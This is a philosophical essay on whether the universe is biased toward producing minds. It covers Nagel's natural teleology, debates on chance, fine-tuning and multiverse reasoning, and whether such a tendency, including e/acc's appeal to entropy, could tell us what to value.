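The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks physics and natural selection can't fully explain why the universe contains minds. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he suggested that nature has a built-in bias toward producing them, with no designer who intends it, and called this natural teleology. If he is right, a further law helps make observers likely, so the argument about observers doesn't have to rely on rising entropy and evolution alone.

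### What Nagel thinks is missing

Thomas (2018) explains in *Intelligibility All the Way Down* that Nagel's case rests on consciousness, reason and value. A complete physical description of a bat's brain wouldn't tell us what it is like to be the bat, so Nagel concludes that physics can't fully explain conscious experience. He accepts that natural selection could have given our ancestors reliable eyesight, but doubts that it explains why we can trust our reasoning about higher mathematics. He also believes that suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks. Evolution would have favoured moral beliefs that helped people reproduce, whether or not they were true, so he infers that evolution can't fully explain our moral judgement.

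For each of these, Nagel asks how a physical creature can have the ability at all, and how such creatures came to exist. He thinks the historical explanation must show that these creatures were "unsurprising if not inevitable".

Yates (2013), in a review of Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos*, reads Nagel as demanding both that minds be more likely than not and that they not be a coincidence. If physics made brains inevitable, and a separate set of laws linked brains to consciousness, minds would be certain to appear. But Nagel would still find it a coincidence that physics had produced exactly what the other laws required.

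Nagel's solution is a law that refers to the outcome. Yates quotes his definition, which requires that the ordinary laws of physics leave more than one future open, and that the futures leading toward life be significantly more probable than those laws alone imply, "simply because they are on the path toward a certain outcome". For example, if the ordinary laws gave a molecule a 50% chance of each of two reactions, and only the first led toward something that can copy itself, then on Nagel's view the first would happen more than half the time.

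### Sober and others on probability

Most reviewers were sceptical or hostile, as Schuessler (2013) reported in *An Author Attracts Unlikely Allies*. In his 2012 review, *Remarkable Facts*, the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that something can be both remarkable and improbable. Beethoven's existence was remarkable, but he could easily never have been born. Sober also argued that an explanation doesn't have to make its result likely. If a couple has two daughters, genetics explains why, though it gives that outcome a probability of only one in four.

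Sober also imagines that consciousness appears at the last of 200 stages, with a 99% chance of getting from each stage to the next. The chance of reaching the last stage from the first is 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 14%. By Nagel's standard, this theory would be wrong or incomplete, even though it describes how consciousness arose and makes every step likely.

It also matters which fact needs explaining. A woman once won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months. Her winning twice was very unlikely, but it was much more likely that somebody, at some time, would win some state lottery twice. Likewise, life on Earth could have been a fluke even if life was likely to appear somewhere. In that case, Nagel would have no reason to add anything to biology.

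Nagel accepts that some events are accidents, but he thinks an explanation of life and mind must show that their appearance was likely. Yates replies that science doesn't have to show that today's pleasant weather was likely, and sees no objective reason to treat consciousness differently. We may treat it differently only because we care about it more.

Nagel also asks whether there was enough time for the mutations that evolution required. Reviewing *Mind and Cosmos* in the London Review of Books, Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that Nagel never says how much time is missing. Biologists have calculated how long some evolutionary changes take. A gene that gives a 1% reproductive advantage can become established in about a thousand generations. In 1994, Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that a flat patch of light-sensitive skin could evolve into an eye with a lens within a few hundred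 thousand years. These results answer part of Nagel's doubt about evolution, but they don't explain how life began.

Godfrey-Smith also questions Nagel's demand that evolution should give us grounds to trust our reasoning, since we can test it more directly. For example, we can see whether bridges that engineers design using mathematics stay up.

### Carroll on the laws of physics

Sean Carroll agrees with Nagel that if physics can't explain consciousness, then physics needs drastic changes. But in *Mind and Cosmos* (2013), a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, Carroll draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that physics is so well tested that the drastic changes it would otherwise need are a good reason to think it *can* explain consciousness.

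Billions of years ago, there were no conscious creatures on Earth, only particles interacting. If those interactions alone would never have produced minds, at some point the particles must have departed from the known laws of physics. Carroll asks when this happened, how the behavior of electrons differed from what their equations predict, and whether energy was still conserved. Nagel admits that he has no theory that answers such questions.

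Nagel's definition can conflict with physics even though it applies only where physics leaves several outcomes open, because a law can be probabilistic and still be precise. If a law gives a reaction a 50% chance and the reaction happens 60% of the time in the long run, the law is wrong.

### How could anyone detect the bias?

A bias of that size would be easy to find. Without it, 10,000 runs of the reaction would go the first way about 5,000 times, give or take 50, so a result of 6,000 would be twenty standard deviations too high. Detecting a rise from 50% to 50.1% would take more than two million runs.

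But such a small bias wouldn't make life likely if life were improbable without it. If life required a thousand of these reactions in a row and had only one chance, each reaction would have to go the right way about 99.93% of the time for life to be more likely than not. Chemists would notice that at once. A smaller bias might be enough if there were many routes to life or many planets where it could start, but then life would also be more likely without a bias.

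Even a clear departure from the expected reaction rate might have an ordinary cause, such as an unnoticed catalyst. A better test would run the same reaction in two identical vessels, then let the product undergo further reactions that could lead toward life in one vessel and have a machine destroy it in the other. Ordinary physics implies that the original reaction would happen equally often in both. If nature favours steps because of where they lead, the reaction should happen more often in the vessel where the product survives, but nothing in known chemistry suggests that it would.

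A bias toward life and mind might have acted only once, at the origin of life on Earth. If so, we couldn't detect it through repeated experiments or observations, and our only evidence would be that life exists.

### White's argument about the origin of life

Many scientists who reject teleology also doubt that life was a fluke. *The Origin of Life*, an article in *American Scientist*, for example, compares the early steps toward life to water flowing downhill. In *Does origins of life research rest on a mistake?* (2007), the philosopher Roger White pointed out that researchers are usually convinced that life wasn't a fluke before they have a theory to replace chance, which he thinks is unreasonable.

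An event happens by chance in White's sense if slightly different conditions would have led to a significantly different result, according to *Origins of life* (2018), a lecture handout on his paper. He doesn't mean that the laws are random.

White illustrates his argument with pebbles on a beach. If they are scattered, we have no reason to doubt that they fell that way by chance, though that exact arrangement was extremely improbable. If they lie in order of size, we suspect that the waves sorted them. If they form a smiling stick figure, we suspect that a person arranged them. Knab, in *Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake*, sets out the general argument roughly as follows.

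1. An observation counts against chance only if it is more probable on some alternative to chance.
2. If life did not arise by chance, something biased the process. This was either an agent with a purpose or impersonal laws and materials.
3. Most scientists do not take an agent seriously.
4. We have no reason to expect impersonal laws to favour life over other arrangements of matter. An agent might produce life because it is valuable, but a blind law can't respond to value.
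5. So life is no more probable given some unknown impersonal bias than it is by chance.
6. So these scientists have no reason to doubt that life arose by chance.

A lottery shows why the fifth step seems plausible. Suppose a million tickets are on sale and number 48,579 wins. The probability of this was one in a million if the draw was fair, and also one in a million if someone rigged it for a ticket that we can't identify in advance. The result is therefore no evidence that anyone rigged the draw.

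White wrote that there is no conceivable reason for blind forces to be "biased toward the marvelous", a phrase Nagel later borrowed to describe the laws he proposes. Both agree that ordinary laws give no reason to expect such a bias. Nagel concludes that there may be laws of another kind, while White is content to attribute life to chance unless it arose on purpose.

### Knab's reply

Knab argues that the fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth. Suppose a coin is either an ordinary fair coin or one that formed naturally in a crack in the Earth. Every weighting of the natural coin is equally likely, so we have no reason to expect it to favour heads. But the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the natural one. Two heads are therefore evidence against the fair coin, though a single head would not be.

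The second head matters because repetition suggests a bias, whatever the bias favours. Knab extends the idea to a typewriter with 26 keys. If each key is equally likely, any particular string of nine letters has a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹³. If the typewriter has an unknown bias, "alkwersbn", which has no repeated letters, is less likely than that, with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. But "alkklaaal", which uses only three different letters, has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, roughly eighty times what it would be if the keys were equally likely.

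White had anticipated something like this and replied that the parts of a self-copying molecule don't form a simple repeating pattern. Knab finds that incredible, because DNA repeats a sugar, a phosphate and four bases. But DNA's repetition is weak evidence about the origin of life, because cells build DNA with enzymes that evolved, and the first self-copying molecule may have been quite different. A 2026 course text, *Chapter 2a Foresight teleology*, warns against this kind of inference from modern biology to early chemistry.

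Another of Knab's examples shows what better evidence would be like. Suppose we fill a thousand paper bags with the molecules of the early Earth and shake them, and 900 of the bags produce something that copies itself. Nobody would call this luck, even if no chemist could explain it. But we have only one Earth, which is equivalent to a single bag, so we don't know how many of the others would have stayed lifeless.

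Knab's second objection works even with a single case. A natural die with 10¹⁸ sides could be fair, or it could always land on one particular side. We give the fair die and each of the 10¹⁸ biased dice the same initial probability. If the die lands on 42, it is then 10¹⁸ times more likely that it always lands on 42 than that it is fair. White is right that the roll doesn't make the fair die any less likely, but its initial probability was only about 1 in 10¹⁸.

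The result depends on the probabilities we start with. If we first give the fair die a probability of 50% and divide the other 50% equally among the biased dice, the fair die still has a probability of 50% after the roll. Knab thinks we should not start with much confidence in chance, because we know little about the conditions in which life or the universe arose. Our ignorance is a good reason to keep looking for a mechanism, but a weaker reason to expect one, because it doesn't justify giving the fair die the same probability as each of the biased ones.

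### The evidence for fine-tuning

Others look for a bias in the constants of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* lists many features of the universe that seem to need the right value for life to be possible. The table gives four of them.

| Feature | If it were larger | If it were smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the strong nuclear force | Above about 50% more, the early universe would have burned nearly all its hydrogen | At about 50% less, stars would have made few elements, if any, heavier than hydrogen |
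| Strength of the weak nuclear force | The encyclopedia gives no limit | At a tenth of its strength, there would be no long-lived stars like the Sun |
| Density differences in the early universe | If much larger, matter on the scale of galaxies would have collapsed into black holes | At a tenth of their size, there would be no galaxies or stars |
| Average density of the very early universe | If slightly higher, the universe would have collapsed before stars could form | If slightly lower, it would have expanded too fast for stars to form |

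Some of these conditions may not need special luck. Many cosmologists think a brief period of very rapid expansion brought the early density close to the required value. A universe with no weak force might be habitable if its other forces were suitably different.

Victor Stenger objected that physicists usually change one constant at a time, even though a change in one might make up for a change in another. Luke Barnes reviewed studies that varied several constants together and concluded that the range that permits life is probably still very small.

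The astrophysicist Fred Adams (2019) found that the constants of physics could vary considerably and still leave the universe habitable. He also found that our universe isn't the most habitable one possible. Life might have had more opportunities if gravity were slightly weaker, the strong force slightly stronger and the early density differences larger.

Barnes and Adams don't necessarily contradict each other. A constant might be able to change by a factor of a hundred without ruling out life, and this range could still be a tiny fraction of the values that a theory allows. If a theory allows any number at all and treats equal ranges as equally likely, every finite range has a probability of zero. "Improbable" therefore means little until someone specifies which values were possible and how likely each was, and we have no other universes to observe to find this out.

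### Goff's argument for cosmic purpose

Philip Goff thinks the evidence leaves only two options. Either the physical constants have life-permitting values by coincidence, or they have those values because those values permit life. In *Purposeful universe*, he puts the odds of a coincidence at less than 1 in 10¹³⁶ and concludes that something at the basic level of reality aims at life. Philosophy Now's *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose* cites a similar figure from Barnes, 1 in 10¹³⁵.

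Goff considers the objection that improbable things happen all the time. His own birth depended on countless accidents, and he doesn't think the universe was aiming at him. He replies that life has value whether or not it comes about. We accept that a stranger won the lottery by luck, but we suspect cheating if the winner is the lottery boss's partner, because this person stood out before the draw.

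Goff overstates one of his examples. He says that if the cosmological constant were a bit bigger, no two particles would ever have met, and that if it were below zero, the universe would have collapsed within a split second. But galaxies could still form with a constant many times larger than ours, and Weinberg's lower bound allows slightly negative values too.

We can state the argument as a comparison of likelihoods. Let R be the fact that the constants permit life. Then

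P(purpose given R)/P(chance given R) = [P(R given purpose)/P(R given chance)] × [P(purpose)/P(chance)].

Suppose that before considering R, we think chance is a thousand times more likely than purpose, and that a cosmic purpose would have a 10% probability of leading to life-permitting constants. Which is more likely after considering R then depends on how probable such constants are by chance.

| Probability of R by chance | R favours purpose by | Final odds |
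|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 for chance |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 for purpose |
| 1 in 10¹³⁶ | 10¹³⁵ to 1 | 10¹³² to 1 for purpose |

Goff's figure depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed over the possible values of the constants. If the figure is right, it should overcome almost any initial doubt about purpose. Knab objects that a single universe can't justify much confidence in any such assumption. An unknown law might have made the actual values likely or inevitable without any purpose behind it.

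The 10% is also open to question. A purpose that aims at life makes life-permitting constants likely, but a purpose could aim at something else. If there were a million equally plausible aims and only one required life, we would have to divide the 10% by about a million. Considering only the purpose that aims at life would not change the final odds, because that purpose would start out a million times less likely. Some defenders of design accept such reductions. Michael Rota argues that even a one-in-a-billion chance of a designer making life possible would be enough for the argument to work, because the probability of life-permitting constants arising by chance is so much smaller.

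Goff would answer that life isn't just one aim among a million, because it is valuable. But if White is right that value can influence only an agent, life's value doesn't help explain what mindless laws do. Goff regards laws with goals, like Nagel's, and a designer with limited powers as possibilities, but he prefers the view that the universe is itself a conscious mind with goals. In an academic paper, he argues that this explains fine-tuning more simply than God or many universes do. This view avoids White's difficulty, but fine-tuning is most of the evidence that the universe is such a mind.

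If the universe is biased toward life, it may also seem odd that its laws make life so hard to get. Jonathan Weisberg makes this argument about a designer. If a designer makes life more likely, and laws that allow life only with precise constants make it less likely, then such laws count against a designer until we learn that life exists. White disagrees. He thinks such laws are not by themselves evidence against design, and that they support it once we know life exists. A designer might, for instance, have chosen the laws for some other reason and only then adjusted the constants, though we have no experience of how designers of universes behave.

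### Do many universes explain fine-tuning?

Goff used to think fine-tuning was evidence for many universes with different constants. He changed his mind because of an objection Ian Hacking made in 1987. Suppose you walk into a casino and see someone roll five sixes at once. If you conclude that people have probably been rolling dice there all night, you commit the inverse gambler's fallacy, because earlier rolls would not have made this one any more likely.

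Suppose that each universe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of permitting life. The chance that at least one universe permits life is 0.1% if there is only one universe, and over 99.99% if there are 10,000. So the fact that some universe permits life is strong evidence for many universes. But the chance that *this* universe permits life is 0.1% in both cases, so the more specific fact that this one does is not evidence for many universes.

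Goff says that we must use the more specific fact, because we should always reason from all the evidence we have. A prosecutor who tells a jury that the accused always carries a knife, but not that it is a butter knife, misleads them without lying. In *Beyond God and atheism* (Oxford University Press, 2024), Goff imagines finding a monkey that types perfect English. Millions of monkeys typing nonsense on other planets would not explain why this one types English.

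P. J. McGrath replied that we could not have found ourselves in a universe without life, so we are more like someone who waits outside the casino until the staff call them in to see five sixes. That person can reasonably infer that there have been many rolls, because a single roll would probably have left them outside. Goff answers by imagining a casino where a sniper in the first room will shoot us as we enter unless the player there is having an extraordinary run of luck. We can't observe an unlucky player, but if we survive, we still have no reason to think that the other rooms are full of players.

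More players would have improved our chances of being there to observe anything in McGrath's casino, but not in Goff's. So the dispute is partly about whether we could have existed only in this universe, or should reason as if we might have turned up in any universe with life. White wrote that we were not "disembodied spirits" waiting for some big bang to produce a home for us. Peter Epstein replied that we were also not spirits watching this particular universe and hoping it would suit us.

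In a comment on Goff's 2024 post, Alex Douglas compares the question to Usain Bolt asking why he is so fast. A geneticist can say that human genes vary enough for a few people to be extremely fast. If Bolt then asks why one of those people is *him*, there may be nothing left for science to explain.

Philosophers still disagree about whether we can infer other universes from fine-tuning. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) proved that a wide class of rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world gives many universes at least some support. The encyclopedia lists Saad (2024) and Ruyant (2025) among the latest to defend the inference, while Paul Draper, Barrett and Sober have defended the requirement to use all the evidence. Simon Friederich suspects that the usual standards of rationality don't settle the question. The charge against this inference doesn't affect Earman's case, in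 which there is independent evidence for other universes.

### Suffering and the hypothesis of indifference

Arguments for cosmic purpose must also use all the evidence. The physical constants permit a great deal of pain as well as life. In a 1989 paper, Draper compared theism with the hypothesis of indifference, which holds that neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on Earth results from the benevolence or malevolence of any nonhuman person. He asked which of the two better predicts when animals and people feel pain and pleasure.

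Pain and pleasure mostly follow biological usefulness. A burn hurts, so an animal pulls away from the fire, and eating is pleasant, so it looks for more food. But an animal dying of an injury goes on suffering after the pain has stopped being useful. Dawkins argued, using the example of dying gazelles, that natural selection would not usually remove such pain. This is therefore roughly what we should expect if nobody cared about the result, whereas a good God would have moral reasons to prevent useless pain. Draper concludes that the pattern is much more probable under the hypothesis of indifference than under theism.

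Natural teleology is compatible with Draper's hypothesis, because a mindless tendency toward life is not a benevolent person. If that tendency leads to life through natural selection, natural teleology even predicts suffering. The pattern of pain counts more heavily against a purpose that aims at value. Suppose that, given that life exists, the pattern is fifty times more probable by chance than under such a purpose. In the table's middle case, the odds in favour of purpose would then fall from 100:1 to 2:1. If Goff's figure of 1 in 10¹³⁶ were right, a fiftyfold reduction would make no practical difference.

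Goff agrees that suffering is strong evidence against an all-powerful and perfectly good God. He mentions a shrew that paralyses its prey and eats it alive over several days. But he thinks a limited designer might have been able to produce intelligent life only through a long and cruel process. This would explain both the physical constants and the suffering. It also adds an assumption we can't check about what the designer could do, which makes the hypothesis less likely before we look at the evidence.

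### A purpose that does not include us

The philosopher Tim Mulgan takes another middle position in *Purpose in the Universe* (2015). He argues that the universe may have a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant, a view he calls "ananthropocentric purposivism". It combines the theist's reasons for believing in a cosmic purpose, including fine-tuning, with the atheist's reasons for doubting that anyone made the universe for us. If we don't matter to the purpose, it is no surprise that people suffer for no reason, or that almost all of space is deadly to us.

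The view is hard to test, because we can't say what a purpose makes likely unless we know something about its aim. Fine-tuning would support it only if the aim required some of the same conditions that life does. For example, if the purpose of the universe were to produce stars, we would expect constants that allow stars. Those constants would also allow life on some planets, even though life was not the aim. Evidence that the constants had to be right for stars therefore can't show whether observers were part of the aim.

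## Would a cosmic tendency toward intelligence tell us what to value?

Even if physics and biology had shown that the universe tends to produce intelligence, we would still have to ask whether anyone should help it do so. People drew moral lessons from the direction of nature long before England proposed dissipative adaptation, and the newer attempts share many of the older ones' problems.

### Spencer and Ostwald

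In 1879 the English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that conduct evolves. Some simple sea creatures release their germ cells into the water and give them no further care. Birds feed their young, and human parents spend years educating theirs. Each stage preserves more life than the one before. At the highest stage, people live in permanently peaceful societies, where they pursue their own ends without obstructing others and often help one another. Spencer thought that the conduct we call good is conduct that is more evolved in this sense.

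In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore objected that Spencer had shown only that some conduct is more evolved, and had then declared it morally better without explaining why. Elsewhere Spencer did give a reason, which was that life is good if it brings more pleasure than pain. But that makes pleasure the test of what is good, and evolution at most a rough guide to it, because more life doesn't always mean more pleasure. A thousand lives with one unit of pleasure each contain less pleasure than a hundred lives with fifty units each.

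According to the encyclopedia article *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald based his theory of values on the law of entropy and thought that value would mean nothing in a world where every process could be reversed. If broken vases regularly reassembled themselves, for example, people would have less reason to be careful with them. Ostwald wanted to replace Kant's categorical imperative with an "energetic imperative" to use energy and not waste it. On this view, even fairness saves energy, because unfair treatment provokes resistance.

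Ostwald drew a lesson of thrift from the second law of thermodynamics, which others use to recommend dissipation. A 60-watt filament bulb and an 8-watt LED give about the same light, but over a thousand hours the filament bulb turns 60 kilowatt-hours of electricity into heat and the LED only 8. Ostwald's rule of thrift favours the LED. A rule to dissipate as much as possible favours the filament bulb, which produces seven and a half times as much entropy. Both bulbs obey the second law, so we can't use it to decide which to buy.

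The sociologist Max Weber criticised Ostwald in a 1909 essay, translated in 1984 as *Energetic Theories of Culture*. Weber complained that scientists often turned their discipline's picture of the world into a view of how to live. Scientific opponents of Darwin tended to arrive at pacifism, while the physicist Ernst Mach derived a duty of altruism from the "hopelessly lost condition" of the individual. Scientists draw such varied morals from their subjects that it is reasonable to suspect some of the values came from elsewhere.

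### Huxley's reply

The biologist T. H. Huxley, one of Darwin's most famous defenders, denied in an 1893 lecture that evolution could tell people how to live. He accepted that our moral feelings evolved, but pointed out that our immoral feelings did too, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Learning how people came to approve of kindness gives us no new reason to be kind, just as learning how we came to enjoy sunsets wouldn't make them more beautiful.

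Huxley also thought the word "fittest" misled people because it sounds like "best". In biology, fitness depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere became cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He did not expect evolution to lead upwards forever. Someone who took moral guidance from the direction of change might therefore have to promote intelligence in one age and its disappearance in another.

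Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on "combating" the cosmic process, because the struggle for existence rewards pushing others aside, while morality requires restraining oneself and helping others survive.

The philosopher John Dewey replied in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898) that Huxley did not maintain this opposition consistently. Human beings are part of nature, so when a doctor treats an infection, one part of nature is acting against another. This is a fair objection to Huxley's wording, but it makes nature even less useful as a moral guide. If everything people do belongs to the cosmic process, telling them to follow that process doesn't rule anything out.

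### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume identified the underlying problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morality would make a series of claims about what is and then, without explanation, start saying what ought to be. He wanted them to explain how an "ought" could be deduced from claims that are "entirely different from it".

Applied to entropy, the argument that Hume was complaining about would run as follows.

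1. The universe tends toward more dissipation.
2. So we should promote dissipation.

To make the argument valid, we have to add the premise that we should promote whatever the universe tends toward. Thermodynamics doesn't support that premise, and it has consequences few people would accept. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that the nutrients in her body return to the ecosystem.

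The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, treats Hume's claim as one about what we can deduce, so facts can still be relevant to ethics. If we should relieve illness, then the fact that a drug cures malaria is a good reason to prescribe it. Facts about entropy can matter in the same way, but only once we have something to value.

Moore's open question challenges the kind of definition someone might use to avoid the gap, such as defining "good" as "tending to increase dissipation". In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, another chapter of the same book, he considers defining "good" as "what we desire to desire". Even if we know that we desire to desire something, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the definition were correct, Moore argues, we would just be asking whether we desire to desire it, which we already know.

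The same test works for dissipation. Someone who knows that a forest fire dissipates energy very quickly can still wonder whether the fire is a good thing, which is a different question from whether it dissipates energy.

Philosophers have raised several objections to Moore's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes one that rests on the "paradox of analysis". If a definition captures a concept completely, it ought to sound trivial, so Moore's test might reject correct definitions merely because they are informative. Another is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do, even though people once wondered whether water was H₂O.

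A defender could say that goodness turned out to be dissipation, much as water turned out to be H₂O. But chemists had evidence, because the composition of water explains how it behaves. The claim about goodness would have to fit at least the clearest cases of good and bad, and it doesn't. If two civilisations produced the same amount of entropy, but people were free and mostly happy in one while most people were slaves in the other, the claim would imply that neither civilisation was better.

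### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the best-known recent attempt to base a programme on dissipation. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon. The movement particularly opposes AI safety, a field that studies the risks of developing artificial intelligence too quickly, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose name e/acc parodies.

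*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written by the movement's founders, says that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. England's equation doesn't support this as a general rule, because it also depends on how accessible each outcome is. The document describes intelligence, companies and states as products of the same process of adaptation, and treats capitalism as a form of intelligence because it directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. It recommends speeding this process up and avoiding heavy regulation.

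The founders also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they don't mind whether intelligent beings are made of living tissue. They think intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe.

Part of their case for competition comes from a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which relates the rise in a population's average fitness to how much fitness varies. Suppose half of a population has one offspring each, the other half has three each, and offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. In the next generation, average fitness rises from 2 to 2.5. If the two halves averaged 1.9 and 2.1 offspring, it would rise by only 0.005. The founders infer that a society needs variety in order to adapt. But fitness in this theorem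 means reproductive success, and a virus can become fitter by infecting more people. There may be good economic arguments for competition, but the theorem doesn't show that whatever spreads in a market is worth having.

### Two charitable readings

Parts of the founders' text make more sense as predictions than as moral principles. The founders write that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because they are better at finding resources. This could be true. If a few civilisations expand into space while the rest stay at home, those few may eventually control most of the energy that civilisations use.

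Fast growth doesn't guarantee survival, however. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If this grew by 2% a year, in about 440 years it would equal all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. To get past this limit, the founders propose looking for energy beyond the solar system. But even a correct prediction wouldn't give us a reason to welcome the outcome, and we might have good reason to try to prevent it.

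We can also read the text as a strategy for people who already want growth. The founders say that *if* someone wants more intelligence in the universe, insisting on the human form is counterproductive. This advice doesn't have to cross Hume's gap because it assumes the goal, but it therefore gives no reason to anyone who doesn't share that goal. Moore likewise allowed that the theory of evolution might help us find out what is possible and how to achieve it, though he called this role "humble" and "ancillary".

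Some of what the founders say fits this reading better than the idea of obeying the universe. The New Atlantis reports that Jezos and another founder, who uses the name Bayeslord, both support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord calls "reliability engineering". If the only goal were to dissipate more energy, human welfare would matter only as a means to that goal.

The founders also want the "light" of consciousness to spread, and they reassure readers that intelligent but unconscious "zombies" would lose to conscious beings in competition. If dissipation were all that mattered, nobody would need this reassurance, because a zombie could produce just as much entropy. And if consciousness used resources without helping organisms survive or reproduce, selection might remove it, much as it has removed the eyes of cave fish. Anyone who would regret that outcome values something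 besides the process that led to it.

Once we recognise these other values, much of the dispute with AI safety researchers no longer depends on thermodynamics. Both sides could want a flourishing civilisation but disagree about whether competition between AI developers is likely to produce one.

In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, the cultural theorist Benjamin Noys (2025), who says he coined the term "accelerationism", criticises e/acc as a corporate version of an older right-wing strand of accelerationism. He traces some of its ideas to the philosopher Nick Land and to science fiction, and compares accelerationism with Italian Futurism, an early twentieth-century art movement that celebrated speed and machines. He warns that treating technology as a mythic force makes it harder to ask who controls it. The phrase "will of the universe" invites this criticism because it attributes the development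 of AI to a physical law, when companies and governments decide which AI systems to build and can be asked to justify those decisions.

### Does a tendency need our help?

If people can't resist the universe's tendency toward intelligence, it will continue whatever they do, and a movement to promote it is unnecessary. If people can resist the tendency, they have a choice, and its existence doesn't determine what they should choose.

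A defender of e/acc could reply that the tendency is neither irresistible nor weak, and that people can make its result arrive sooner. The founders ask their followers to help accelerate the process. But we have no reason to hasten something just because it will happen eventually, as the example of our own deaths shows. A strong tendency sometimes gives us a practical reason to act, but that may be a reason to oppose it, as engineers do when they design bridges to withstand gravity.

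The process's success so far doesn't show what we should value either. Competition preserves whatever lasts or spreads well, including some things nearly everyone would like to be rid of, such as antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Moore allowed that evolution might have brought improvement on the whole. But to know this, we would need to judge its results by some standard other than their survival, and we could then use that standard to decide what to do next.

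### If the universe really had a purpose

Moore made an exception for arguments that rely on "metaphysical presuppositions", which he discussed separately. A value realist, who thinks that some things are good whatever anyone believes, might use this exception. Nagel and Goff could argue that the universe favours intelligence *because* intelligence is valuable. The universe's direction would then be evidence of what is good, much as a competent doctor's prescription is evidence that a drug will help, even though the prescription doesn't make the drug work.

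This is a better argument than the one from dissipation because it includes a reason for the tendency to match what is valuable. It relies on what Kahane called grounded correspondence. A tendency that results only from counting microstates isn't grounded in value, so people who derive the universe's direction from the second law can't use the realist's reply. The realist also has to show that the universe favours what is good. Checking this would mean comparing what it favours with what we already have reason to value, and the amount of useless suffering in nature would count against a close match.

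We don't usually think that people must serve the purpose for which they were made, and this counts against the view that a cosmic purpose gives us reasons directly, whether or not we see the value in it. Suppose a couple have a daughter so that someone will run the family farm, and she becomes a nurse. She has done nothing wrong merely by disappointing them. If the village depended on the farm for food, she would have a reason to stay, but the reason would be that people might go hungry.

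In the same way, people could have good reason to contribute to a cosmic purpose if its goal were worthwhile. Even if that goal were intelligence, we would still have to decide whether more minds would be better than fewer, happier ones. It also wouldn't follow that humans should let machines replace them, because the value of intelligence would be a reason to protect the intelligent beings who already exist.
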